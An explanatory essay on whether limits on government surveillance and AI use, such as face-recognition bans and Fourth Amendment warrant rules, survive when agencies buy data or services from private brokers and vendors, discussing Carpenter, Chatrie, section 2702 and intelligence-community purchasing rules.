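# Do restrictions on government AI use survive procurement through private intermediaries?

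## Rules on agencies and the ways a vendor can supply the work

A restriction is a binding limit on what a public agency may do, such as how it may watch people or use the information it collects. In the United States, restrictions come from the federal Constitution, statutes, city ordinances, agencies' policies for their own staff, and sometimes contracts. Agencies can also get data or services through an intermediary, a private firm or organisation that stands between the agency and the data, search, analysis or decision. For example, a police department can subscribe to a database of phone locations, pay a company to search one, take alerts from a private camera network, or hand a whole job to a contractor. Many of the restrictions on agencies do not directly apply to intermediaries.

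The practice is common. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole*, a briefing from a law and policy institute that campaigns for tighter rules, lists the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Department of Defense and the Internal Revenue Service among the agencies that have reportedly bought phone-location data. The institute also argues that AI makes such purchases a greater threat to privacy, because agencies can now use software to turn bulk records into a comprehensive picture of someone's private life.

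How much of a restriction on government AI use survives procurement depends mostly on what the restriction applies to and how much of the work the vendor does before anything reaches the agency.

### What a restriction attaches to

Some restrictions apply only to a particular agency. For example, one New York City Police Department (NYPD) policy binds no one outside the department. It lets investigators compare a suspect's photograph only with a stock of arrest and parole photographs, unless a senior official approves a wider search in a specific case. A judge described the policy in *The People of the State of New York v. Zuhdi A*, a 2025 criminal case published by FindLaw.

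Other restrictions apply to an act, such as searching without a warrant, to data, or to a tool. New York's vehicle law restricts data. The state may release a driving licence photograph only to the person in it, for a national register of drivers, or under a court order, judicial warrant or subpoena, regardless of which agency asks. San Francisco restricts a tool by barring its departments from using face recognition, which the city's Administrative Code defines as an automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify a person from their face.

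Real rules tend to be mixtures, which makes them easy to misread. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, for example, works largely as a rule about who the seller is, though it looks like a rule about data. According to the Brennan Center, it prohibits phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to government agencies. It does not cover data brokers, firms that collect or aggregate personal data and sell it or access to it, because they barely existed in 1986. A phone company can therefore sell records to a broker, which can sell the same records to an agency.

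### Why a rule about actors is the easiest to lose

To get round a rule about data or tools, an agency has to find different data that will do the same job, or a different tool. A rule about actors is easier to get round, because the agency only has to find somebody else to do the work, which it can do through procurement.

The Zuhdi A. case shows how little effort this can take. The NYPD's own face recognition had failed to identify a suspect in an April 2024 incident, so the department circulated the suspect's picture. A city fire marshal saw it and ran it through Clearview AI, a commercial product licensed by the fire department that searches for faces in images from across the web. The search returned hundreds of results, including graduation and prom photographs from a high school in Ossining, New York. The marshal emailed them to an NYPD detective, who had a name about two hours later.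 The marshal then pulled the suspect's driving licence photograph, which the police could not have got without a court's permission, and the police put it in the array from which the complainant picked out the defendant. Neither side disputed that the police needed both the Clearview search and the licence photograph to identify the defendant.

The judge found that these steps clearly violated NYPD policy and that the detective had tacitly adopted them. But the policy binds the NYPD, and the marshal worked for the fire department. The judge dismissed the case on speedy-trial grounds, after finding that prosecutors had not been diligent in disclosing the fire department's records, and did not decide whether the face search was lawful. The intermediary here was another public agency using a vendor's product, not a private firm, but in both arrangements the work moves to someone outside the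 agency that the policy binds.

Bans on a tool have the same gap when they forbid only the city from using it. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) reviewed 17 local bans and found six cities where officials said that police could still get results from someone else. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts technology that another government entity operates. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for it under protest, told colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition." A police spokesman in Madison, Wisconsin, said that officers could use face recognition that businesses provide. His counterpart in Easthampton, Massachusetts, said that police there would accept results from other police agencies but not from businesses.

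In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief claimed both sources. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied that the city's ban has no exceptions and forbids spending any resources on face recognition, including staff time. Marlow's reading seems the stronger one for anything the police request, since making a request takes staff time. It is less clearly right for an unsolicited tip, because the officer who reads it may not know how the sender got the name.

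San Francisco's rules address face recognition results from another agency, though not very clearly. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, a city department may not obtain, retain, access or use face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", or any information obtained from it. The present text dates from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019). Read literally, it doesn't cover a match that another agency ran on its own machines. Yet the next subsection excuses a department that inadvertently receives face recognition results, provided it did not request them and logs the receipt. That exception would be almost pointless if the ban didn't cover outside results.

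The San Francisco police have conceded that the city's facial recognition ban covers searches they ask others to run. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that the department requested at least five such searches. A police spokesman admitted that the requests violated the ban and said that the officers had no authority to make them, according to SFist's *SFPD Skirting SF's Facial Recognition Ban by Just Farming Requests Out* (2024). The department faced no consequences. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney of the city, alleged a practice that is harder to prove, in which the police send out "be on the lookout" bulletins with a suspect's face as an unspoken request for a search. The spokesman denied this.

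The city's code is looser for surveillance technology other than face recognition. A department needs the Board of Supervisors' approval before it agrees to regularly receive information from an outsider's surveillance technology. Without such an agreement, it may generally receive and use information that outsiders have gathered.

### The Constitution and private parties

The US Constitution's provisions also apply to government bodies and officials and not to private people or organisations, except for the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery, as *State Action Doctrine*, a paper in the University of Richmond's collection, explains. Someone who complains of a constitutional violation generally has to show state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Cmty. Access Corp. v. Halleck* concerned a private corporation that New York City had designated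 to run the public access channels on a cable system. The Court held that a private body may count as a state actor when it performs a function that traditionally only government has performed, and that providing a forum for speech is not such a function. A government licence, contract or monopoly does not on its own make a private body a state actor, according to the summary in Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), though courts have other tests for contractors.

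Whether the Fourth Amendment applies depends on what was done as well as who did it. It prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, so a court first has to decide whether the police searched anything. The older test was whether the police physically intruded on private property. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a listening device on a phone booth, courts have also protected privacy itself. Under the current test, stated by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), government intrusion generally counts as a search if a person tries to keep something private and society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable. A search can be lawful, but police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a neutral magistrate may issue only if they show probable cause and specify what they will search. If there was no search, the Fourth Amendment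 does not require the police to have a warrant, probable cause or any other reason.

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection in information that they voluntarily hand over to others, including businesses. The doctrine's first main case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents investigating an illegal distillery subpoenaed two banks and obtained copies of Mitch Miller's cheques, deposit slips and statements. The banks did not tell Miller. The Court held that these were the banks' business records, not Miller's private papers, and that a depositor "takes the risk" that the bank will pass on what it learns, even if the depositor revealed it for a limited purpose and in confidence. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court extended this reasoning to phone numbers. After a robbery victim in Baltimore received threatening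 calls, the phone company installed a device, at police request and without a warrant, to record the numbers that the suspect dialled. The Court reasoned that callers know they must convey those numbers to the company and so assume the risk of disclosure, even if automatic switching equipment handles the numbers instead of a human operator. The Court has since held, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and in *Chatrie*, that phone-location records fall outside the doctrine. In both cases, police had compelled a company to produce the records.

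*Miller* has limits that matter for bulk data purchases. The government in that case used narrowly directed subpoenas, and the Court noted in a footnote that it was not dealing with a wide-ranging inquiry into intimate matters at the unreviewed discretion of officials. The Court also distinguished a California decision in which a bank had given account statements to the police after an informal oral request, with no legal process. An open-ended purchase looks more like the situations the Court distinguished than the one it decided.

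The third-party doctrine and the state action requirement are separate obstacles, and using an intermediary can create either one for a claimant. In *Smith*, the phone company had acted for the police, so the Court assumed state action, but Smith lost because the Court found no search. If a private firm breaks into someone's files entirely on its own initiative, the intrusion is clear, but the Fourth Amendment does not apply to the firm.

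### Four forms of supply

First, a vendor can sell data to the agency, which stores and analyses it itself. The Brennan Center notes that the Department of Defense bought location data that came from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Rules on what data the agency may keep or how it may analyse that data can apply to this form of supply, because the records are on the agency's own systems.

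A vendor can also keep the data and sell searches of it. Fog Data Science, a broker in Virginia, sells searches to state and local police through a product called Fog Reveal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that the location data comes from people's phones and passes through a chain of businesses before reaching the police. Comparitech's *Fog Data Science* describes two kinds of search. In an area search, the officer draws a box on a map and gets the location, time and device number of every phone that was inside it. In a device search, the officer gets one phone's history, going back to 2017.

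A subscription to Fog typically costs $6,000 to $9,000 and covers 100 queries a month. PBS's *How an Obscure Cellphone Tracking Tool Provides Police Mass Surveillance* gives a price of $7,500 a year, which suggests that the range is also yearly. If so, a department that uses its full allowance pays between $5 and $7.50 a search. *Police Quietly Obtain Private Location Data with a Checkbook* (2022), from POGO, a group that monitors government misconduct, argues that Fog gives local police capabilities that only the largest federal agencies used to have. The police in Greensboro, North Carolina, let their subscription lapse because, they said, it did not "independently benefit investigations".

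A vendor can also run the search itself and supply the agency with a finding or an alert. In New Orleans, a private organisation called Project NOLA ran face recognition on its own network of cameras. When the software found a possible match for a wanted person, a mobile app sent officers the person's name and current location, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. The police suspended the arrangement after the Washington Post exposed it. According to the ACLU, it had by then run in secret for two years and played a role in dozens of arrests, and it violated a city law that allowed face recognition only under certain conditions.

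Finally, a vendor can perform the whole function. For example, the city chose a corporation to run Manhattan's public access channels. In policing, the equivalent would be a contractor that decides whom to watch and which tools to use, then reports back to the agency. The agency may then know little about how the contractor reached its conclusions.

### A police department and a protest

Suppose a city police department wants to know who attended a protest. It needs a warrant to compel a company to hand over phone-location records, and a warrant is hard to get because attending a protest is not a crime and does not supply probable cause. A city ordinance also bars the department from using face recognition. But vendors are willing to sell information about who was there, and the department has money to buy it.

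| The vendor... | What the vendor does | What reaches the department |
|---|---|---|
| sells data | Delivers a file of phone locations covering the city | Device numbers, times and coordinates; police analysts pick out the phones that were in the square and follow each one home |
| sells searches | Keeps the records and answers queries | A list of every phone inside a box that an officer draws around the square, then the past movements of any phone on the list |
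| sells a finding or alert | Runs face recognition on footage from its own cameras | Names of likely attendees, possibly while the march is still going on |
| performs the whole function | Monitors protests under contract, with sources and tools of its own choosing | A report on who organised and attended, or only a warning with no names in it |

The department has not compelled anyone to produce records in any of these cases, nor has it run face recognition on its own computers. It is still unclear in each case whether the department has stayed within the law. A court might treat the purchase of location records as a search or as an ordinary transaction on an open market. The list of names might count as information obtained from a forbidden tool, depending on the ordinance's wording and whether an officer asked for the list. If the contractor went too far, the people it watched would have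 to show that its conduct was attributable to the city before they could rely on the Constitution.

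## Buying data that would need a warrant to compel

Data brokers sell agencies much the same location records that the police generally need a warrant to compel from a phone company or Google. The FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it was still buying such data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). By mid-2026 no court had directly ruled on whether such a purchase is a search under the Fourth Amendment, though the Supreme Court's *Chatrie* decision that June made the agencies' position harder to defend.

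### From a phone app to an agency's query

Most of the data comes from ordinary apps, such as those for weather, navigation, fitness, dating and coupons. These apps ask for permission to read the phone's location, though many don't really need it. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes how brokers pay developers to include a software development kit, a small package of the broker's code, in their apps. Once the user grants the app permission, the kit can send the phone's coordinates to the broker, sometimes even when the app isn't open. The user doesn't see this happen, and one broker's kit may be in hundreds of apps.

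Brokers also get locations from advertising auctions. When an app has an advertising slot to fill, an automated auction sells it within milliseconds. To help advertisers decide what to bid, the auction system sends them data that may include the phone's coordinates, its internet address, the app in use and an advertising ID, which distinguishes one device from another. Many firms receive this data, and losing bidders can keep it too, so a broker that joins the auctions needs no deal with the app's developer. According to an EFF report cited by Resch, US Customs and Border Protection has acknowledged that some of the location data it bought came from these auctions.

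An aggregator then combines records from many suppliers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the aggregator Gravy Analytics bought from suppliers who had bought from other suppliers. Gravy's subsidiary Venntel, a main source for federal agencies, has advertised data on hundreds of millions of devices, with billions of location signals a day. After several resales, it may be hard to tell which app a record came from or what the app's user agreed to.

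Brokers can also sort the records by subject before they sell them. *End-Running Warrants* (Sobel, 2023) describes a package from the broker SafeGraph that covered visitors to Planned Parenthood's 600 locations. Each week of data showed how long people stayed, where they had come from and where they went afterwards. SafeGraph withdrew the package after the draft of the Supreme Court's 2022 abortion decision leaked, but 32 other brokers were still selling similar data that August.

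Finally, an agency searches the records, which usually contain an advertising ID instead of a name. This does little to protect anonymity, because a phone that is at the same house at night and the same office during working hours is easy to connect to a person.

### Carpenter and a week of cell-site records

*Carpenter* (2018) arose from a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores. Officers used a court order, but no warrant, to demand suspect Timothy Carpenter's cell-site records from wireless carriers. A phone creates one of these records whenever it connects to a nearby cell site, and carriers keep them for their own purposes, such as finding weak spots in the network. Resch explains that the order required only specific facts giving reasonable grounds to think the records were relevant to an investigation, a much lower standard than the probable cause needed for a warrant.

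The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search and generally required a warrant. A phone goes almost everywhere its owner goes, including into homes and doctors' offices. Because the records cover everyone and reach back in time, the police can trace a person's movements during a period when nobody suspected them.

The government relied mainly on the third-party doctrine, arguing that under *Miller* and *Smith*, Carpenter had lost protection for his location records by revealing his location to his carrier. The Court refused to extend the doctrine to these records because they reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers do. It also reasoned that people don't share them in any ordinary sense, since phones generate them automatically and modern life more or less requires a phone. But the Court called its decision narrow. It did not overturn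 *Miller* or *Smith*, decide whether police need a warrant for less than a week of records, or address collection for foreign affairs or national security.

### Chatrie and two hours of Location History

*Chatrie* began with the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. The robber took $195,000 and appeared on camera to be talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to produce data on the phones that were inside a boundary at a given time. This one covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union and was directed at Google, which then stored location data for users who had switched on a service called Location History. More than 500 million people worldwide had done so.

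Google first produced records without names for 19 users who had been inside the circle during a one-hour window. The police cut the list to nine, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements inside and outside the circle. It then identified three of them, including Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery.

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's data. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion relied heavily on a comparison with *Carpenter*.

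| | *Carpenter* (2018) | *Chatrie* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Cell-site records held by wireless carriers | Location History held by Google |
| Precision | An area of one-eighth to four square miles | About 20 metres, with an estimate of the floor of a building |
| Frequency | 101 readings a day on average | A reading every two minutes or so, about 720 a day |
| Period at issue | Seven days or more | Two hours |
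| How the police got them | Court order without a warrant | Geofence warrant |
| Vote that it was a search | 5–4 | 6–3 |

The government argued that two hours of data reveals too little for the Fourth Amendment to apply. The Court replied that even one trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can be private, and that the police could use a short extract to see who went to a gun show or a political rally. It also rejected the idea that the Amendment applies only to large intrusions. In *Katz*, the phone booth case, the police recorded just 18 minutes of conversation. A two-hour limit also protects less than it seems to, because the police can choose, with hindsight, any two hours from a record of everything.

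The government also argued that Location History was optional, unlike cell-site records. The Court pointed out that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and warned Android users that their phones might not "work correctly" otherwise. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often it would record their location, how precisely, or that it might give the results to the government. Almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something. If they lost their constitutional protection each time they opted in, they could keep it only by not using the phone.

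Five justices joined this reasoning. Justice Neil Gorsuch supplied the sixth vote but would drop both the reasonable-expectations test and the third-party doctrine. He considered Location History to be Chatrie's property because Google's terms described it as the user's information and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. In his view, people still own property they leave with someone else for a limited purpose, as a driver leaves car keys with a valet.

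Justice Samuel Alito's dissent argued that the third-party doctrine should have decided the case, because Chatrie had chosen to give Google his location and Google could use it for its own business. Alito also distinguished *Carpenter*, because the police had asked for two hours of data centred on a public place, from a service that most account holders did not use. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who accepts *Carpenter*, agreed that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in data about public movements that he had disclosed voluntarily. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Alito's opinion that said the Court should not have decided the question.

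Chatrie may gain nothing from the ruling. The Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says this good-faith exception will almost certainly apply. Since July 2025, Google has kept Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

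That change could make brokers more attractive to investigators. Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020 and was the only company known to respond to them. Many other apps still collect locations. The UNC School of Government gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice covers precise location and sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep it. The police would now normally need a warrant to compel those records, but they could buy data on the same phones from a broker instead.

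### The gap in section 2702

Brokers can pass phone companies' records to agencies because of a gap in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. Under 18 U.S.C. 2702, a company that provides communications or data storage services to the public may not knowingly give a customer's records to a governmental entity. There are exceptions, including for emergencies and customer consent, and the government can use a warrant or another legal order where the Act allows. But the same section lets the company give those records to anyone who is not a governmental entity. Providers generally may not disclose the contents of messages to private buyers, however.

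A broker that only resells records is not such a provider, so the section does not apply to it. A carrier would have a weaker defense if it sold records to a broker knowing they would go straight to an agency, because the section covers knowing disclosure. A chain of resellers makes that knowledge hard to prove.

Much app data may fall outside section 2702 from the start, because a torch app or a coupon app may not count as a communications or storage provider. If it doesn't, the section would not stop it from selling users' locations directly to the police.

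In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the Federal Communications Commission in its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' location data, Techdirt reported. The ruling may deter carriers from supplying brokers, but it does little about data collected through software kits and advertising auctions, which don't depend on the carriers.

Sobel concludes that existing statutes do not prohibit agencies from buying this data without a warrant. Bills to prohibit such purchases have not passed, so the Fourth Amendment is the main possible federal barrier.

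### The case that a purchase is not a search

Agencies rely on a narrow reading of *Carpenter*. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that the decision did not require a warrant to buy or use commercially available information (CAI) for intelligence purposes. CAI is the intelligence community's name for data that anyone can buy. Gilmore's *Law Enforcement's Use of Commercially Acquired Information* (2025) defends the legality of such purchases more generally. Sobel reaches the same conclusion with some regret and argues for it in more detail.

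Sobel accepts that phone users reasonably expect privacy in the records that brokers sell, and that they don't lose this protection by accepting an app's terms of service. But Sobel argues that buying the records doesn't meet the state action requirement, because a government buying on the open market acts as an ordinary market participant and exercises no coercive power. Sobel adds that paying the broker doesn't make it an arm of the state, because the agency had no part in collecting the data and the prospect of profit is not compulsion.

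The market-participant argument seems the weakest part of this. Sobel's examples are the US Olympic Committee and an association that ran school sports in Tennessee. Both were formally private bodies, so the Court had to decide whether their conduct counted as the government's. It held that the Tennessee association was a state actor when it enforced its rules. A police department's purchase is plainly government conduct. The Fourth Amendment also still binds the government in roles that private parties share, such as employer. The Court recognised this in *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), a case about a public hospital's search of an employee's office. The harder question is whether a police purchase of data is a search.

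Sobel has a better argument here. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a package, found white powder and called in federal agents. An agent who looked again learned nothing that the employees had not already learned, so the Court held that this second look needed no warrant. Sobel reads the case to mean that the government needs no warrant if a private party has already searched the material and handed it over voluntarily, and the government does not go beyond the private search. Brokers examine and process their data before they sell it, and they sell willingly. On this view, the broker has already invaded the user's privacy, and the agency merely receives the result.

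But an agency that queries a broker's database often goes beyond what the broker knew. The broker's computers have processed billions of points, but the officer who draws a box on the map may well be the first person to ask where someone sleeps or which phones were in a square during a march. Courts have taken such differences seriously. In *United States v. Lichtenberger*, which Sobel discusses, a woman searched her boyfriend's laptop and showed an officer a sample of what she had found. An appeals court held that the officer's search went too far because it exceeded hers.

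A related objection is that an agency can combine purchased records with others and so learn more than the broker could. Sobel replies that *Jacobsen* already allowed for officers who knew more about a suspect than the private searcher did. This reply may work for background knowledge, but it is less convincing for a query that extracts a person's movements from the purchased records themselves.

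The *Jacobsen* argument therefore gets stronger as the vendor does more of the work. It is weak for raw data and searches, and strongest when the vendor reached a finding before any agency asked. If the vendor makes the finding at an agency's request, a different rule may apply, because a private party's search counts as the government's when that party acts as the government's agent.

*Chatrie* also poses a problem for Sobel's argument, which predates it. Google had collected and processed all of Chatrie's records, and could use them to sell advertising. If a company's own handling of the data were enough to defeat a user's expectation of privacy, Chatrie should have lost. So the argument has to rest on the difference between a company that the police compel to hand over data and one that sells it willingly.

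Sobel supports that distinction with *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), in which an undercover officer bought magazines from a shop and the Court found no search or seizure. But the defendant in *Macon* was the clerk who had sold the magazines. A broker that sells location records gives up none of its own privacy, and the people in the records have not agreed to the sale. Sobel accepts that brokers cannot consent to a search on users' behalf. *Jacobsen* is more useful to the agencies, since the owners of the package had not consented either.

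Gilmore would avoid much of this by denying that users have any reasonable expectation of privacy in data that is for sale. Courts judge an intrusion on the facts at the time it happens, and the records are already on the market when an agency buys them. The nearest precedent is probably *California v. Greenwood* (1988), in which the Court held that people have no protected privacy in rubbish they leave at the kerb, where anyone could look through it. But householders know they have put their rubbish out, whereas most phone users have never heard of the brokers who hold their records.

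The market is also probably less open than this argument requires. If a broker offers a product only to government customers, an agency can't say that any member of the public could have bought it. Some of the sales may also have been unlawful. Gilmore cites a 2024 case in which the FTC treated the broker X-Mode's sale of location data to the US military without users' express consent as unlawful. A private firm's wrongdoing does not by itself make the government's conduct a search, but it is odd to treat an unlawful sale as proof that people had stopped expecting privacy.

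### The case that it is

Dori Rahbar's *Laundering Data* (2022) and Matthew Tokson's *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024) are the main academic critiques of the practice. In Sobel's summary, Rahbar and Tokson treat a purchase as a search because users reasonably expect privacy in the records, however the government acquires them. Sobel objects that they do not explain why a purchase is state action. Orin Kerr, who thinks such purchases are constitutional, has also said it is unclear how the state action doctrine applies to sales of records.

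The critics have good support for the claim that a search doesn't require compulsion. The police forced nobody to do anything in *Katz*, or in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), where they pointed a thermal imager at a house, yet both were searches. The critics still have to show that it doesn't matter whether the police or a private company did the original watching.

Jake Laperruque, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, compares buying data to police paying a landlord $100 for a spare key instead of asking a judge for a warrant, a comparison Resch quotes with approval. It illustrates that payment can't supply authority the seller never had, but the police in the example still enter the home themselves. A data broker is more like a landlord who has already gone inside, copied the tenant's diary, and is now selling copies to anyone. That version is closer to *Jacobsen*, and the answer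 is less obvious.

Agencies might do better to compare the broker to a paid informant. The police can pay someone to repeat what a suspect said without violating the suspect's Fourth Amendment rights. The usual explanation is that people who confide in others take the risk that their listeners will talk. The third-party doctrine rests on the same reasoning, but the Court declined to apply that doctrine to phone locations in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. If phone users don't accept the risk that a company will give the police records of their movements, it is hard to see why they would accept the risk that a company will sell those records.

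*Chatrie* strengthens this part of the critics' case most. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that the decision should end any claim that brokered location data falls outside the Fourth Amendment. People at least knew they were using a Google service, whereas someone who installs a torch app or a prayer app has little reason to expect it to supply data to a broker. *Chatrie* also removes the argument that a purchase is harmless if it covers only a short period. Resch adds that brokers may hold months or years of records, often more precise than those in *Carpenter*.

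The decision's wording leaves unclear whether it covers data the police buy. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that police intrude on a protected interest "when they demand the information", which describes a warrant or a subpoena. Elsewhere it spoke of police who acquire or access location records, which would cover a purchase. It also denied that information people share by using their phones "can be freely passed on to the government". That comes close to describing a voluntary sale, but the Court was explaining why the third-party doctrine did not protect a compelled disclosure, and no broker was involved in the case.

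The critics now seem to have the stronger argument about location records, at least when the police buy them to investigate crime. The agencies rely on a distinction between compelling and buying that has little to do with the Court's reasons for protecting the records. Still, *Jacobsen* remains good law, and a lower court could follow it until the Supreme Court says otherwise.

Gorsuch's property approach might not help the critics much. Chatrie could edit and delete his Location History, and Google promised to protect it from unauthorised access. Someone whose coordinates were shared in an advertising auction usually has no contract with the broker and no practical control over the broker's copy. A court could still find that the records belonged to the user and that the app had no right to sell them, but it would have to go well beyond Gorsuch's opinion.

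### What Chatrie leaves for the agencies

One argument still open to agencies is that users consented to the sale of their data. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the decision does not settle when a user has "truly shared" data, or what kind of consent would let a company make money from location data. The majority relied partly on what Google's prompt left out, so an agency would have a better argument if an app had told people plainly that it would sell a minute-by-minute record of their movements, including to the police. The agency would then have to show which users had seen the notice, which could be difficult if the records had passed through several resellers.

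Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has argued that the Fourth Amendment is not a concern when the data it buys is tied to advertising IDs instead of phone numbers. Laperruque and Ringrose call this argument spurious, because buyers can work out whom the IDs belong to. *Chatrie* offers them some support, because the Court treated the first two rounds of Google's disclosures as steps in a search and required the warrant to justify each one, even though the records had no names attached. The Court did not discuss whether obtaining unnamed records would be a search if the police never asked for names.

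Agencies also buy a lot of data besides location data, such as social media records and browsing histories. Gilmore argues that most of it is still covered by the third-party doctrine. The *Chatrie* majority suggested that emails, photographs and calendars stored with a technology company are private in much the same way as Location History, but it set no general rule. In dissent, Alito asked whether the police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, and the majority did not answer.

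Intelligence agencies, unlike the police, can also argue for a foreign intelligence exception to the warrant requirement. *Carpenter* did not address national security, and *Chatrie* arose from an ordinary robbery. Gilmore thinks courts would almost certainly recognise such an exception, even where a purchase included protected records. The Defense Intelligence Agency could therefore largely keep its 2021 position, while a police department that bought the same file to solve a burglary would have to defend the purchase on other grounds.

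A definitive answer may take years. Laperruque and Ringrose point out that agencies' secrecy about their purchases makes it hard to find one to challenge, and that the Supreme Court ruled on the warrant in *Chatrie* seven years after it was issued.

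## What agencies have bought and how their purchasing rules worked

No court has ruled on these purchases, so federal agencies have themselves written and enforced most of the limits on what they buy. The intelligence agencies now have fairly detailed rules. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), had less detailed rules and violated them.

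### What agencies have confirmed and what others have reported

Agencies rarely announce what they buy, so the public record comes from letters to senators, contract databases, an audit and journalism. Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. AI Analytics' *SpyLedger procurement and oversight*, an online register, summarises several of the agencies' own documents. POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole* relies partly on press reports for its list of departments that have bought data.

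| Agency | What it bought | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Internet traffic records, some of them wholly domestic | NSA letter, December 2023 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Worldwide smartphone location data, through another agency | DIA memo, January 2021 |
| CBP | Phone location data, December 2018 to September 2023 | CBP privacy assessment, August 2024 |
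| ICE | Access to two location databases under nine contracts, fiscal years 2019 and 2020 | DHS audit, September 2023 |
| FBI | Location data, still buying in March 2026 | FBI statement to the Senate |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | App location data from Venntel, until 2020 | Press report |
| Internal Revenue Service | Phone location data, used to look for suspects | Press report |
| ICE | Licences for the Cobweb and Tangles software, September 2025 | Federal contract record |
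| ICE | Webloc, a location-tracking product, in 2025 | Press reports |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) | Webloc, under a contract it decided to end in June 2026 | Members of Congress, relaying what ATF told them |

The NSA, which collects foreign communications, confirmed to Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of these purchases, that it bought netflow data. This data shows which internet addresses exchanged traffic and when, but not the contents. Some of the traffic began and ended in the United States. The NSA denied buying location data from phones or vehicles known to be in the country. That denial does not cover phones whose location the agency had not established, and it describes only the agency's practice in December 2023.

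The DIA's purchases are harder to trace because it paid another, unnamed agency to buy the data, according to AI Analytics. A search for a DIA contract with a location broker might find nothing. The DIA received data from around the world, separated out the U.S. location points and required staff to get approval before using them. The DIA also buys data from LexisNexis, according to BigDATAwire's *Where US Spy Agencies Get American's Personal Data From* (2023).

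ICE's purchase of Webloc under its 2025 contract has been reported but not confirmed. The federal spending record shows that ICE signed a purchase order with the surveillance company Penlink on 16 September 2025 for software to gather open-source information for criminal investigations, and had committed $2,284,750 to it by September 2026. The record names Cobweb and Tangles but not Webloc. The claim that the deal included Webloc comes from press reports, which about 70 members of Congress relied on in a March 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026). The reports may well be right, since a short contract description need not list every product. ICE could have clarified this at a briefing for Wyden's staff on 10 February 2026, but cancelled it the day before without explanation.

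Agencies have reportedly bought more than location data. The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* cites reporting that ICE searched a database of insurance claims and medical bills to find people to deport, and that airlines sold passengers' flight data to DHS.

### What the intelligence agencies' policy requires

In January 2022 a panel of advisers told the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, that the agencies were buying more and more commercial data but did not know how much they had, what kinds it included or what they were doing with it. The agencies also had no common position on *Carpenter*, according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023). EPIC, a privacy group, obtained the panel's report through a freedom of information request.

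ODNI accepted the panel's recommendations and issued a framework in May 2024. In December 2024, it replaced the framework with a binding policy, Intelligence Community Policy Memorandum 504 (01), and in February 2025 it made a technical amendment to the policy. The policy, *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*, sets general principles for all commercially available information (CAI) and stricter rules for what it calls Sensitive CAI.

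Its definition of CAI is wider than the name suggests, because it also includes data that companies supply only to the government.

A dataset counts as Sensitive CAI if it meets two conditions. First, the agency must get it through a commercial transaction, either for a fee or in something like a free trial. Second, the agency must know or reasonably expect that the data contains at least one of the following:

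- a substantial volume of information that can identify US persons, a category that covers citizens and permanent residents;
- more than a minimal volume of data on traits such as race, religion, political opinions, health or finances, traceable to particular US persons;
- more than a minimal volume of data on sensitive activities, such as a person's pattern of life or participation in a peaceful assembly.

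A file of phone locations from the protest described earlier would probably qualify under the last of these. An intelligence agency could not avoid the rules just because the file has no names in it. The policy treats a phone's location history over an extended period as identifying information if someone could link it to a person using other data. According to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, ICE officials had taken the opposite view of their own purchases, claiming that the data was anonymised and so fell outside federal privacy requirements.

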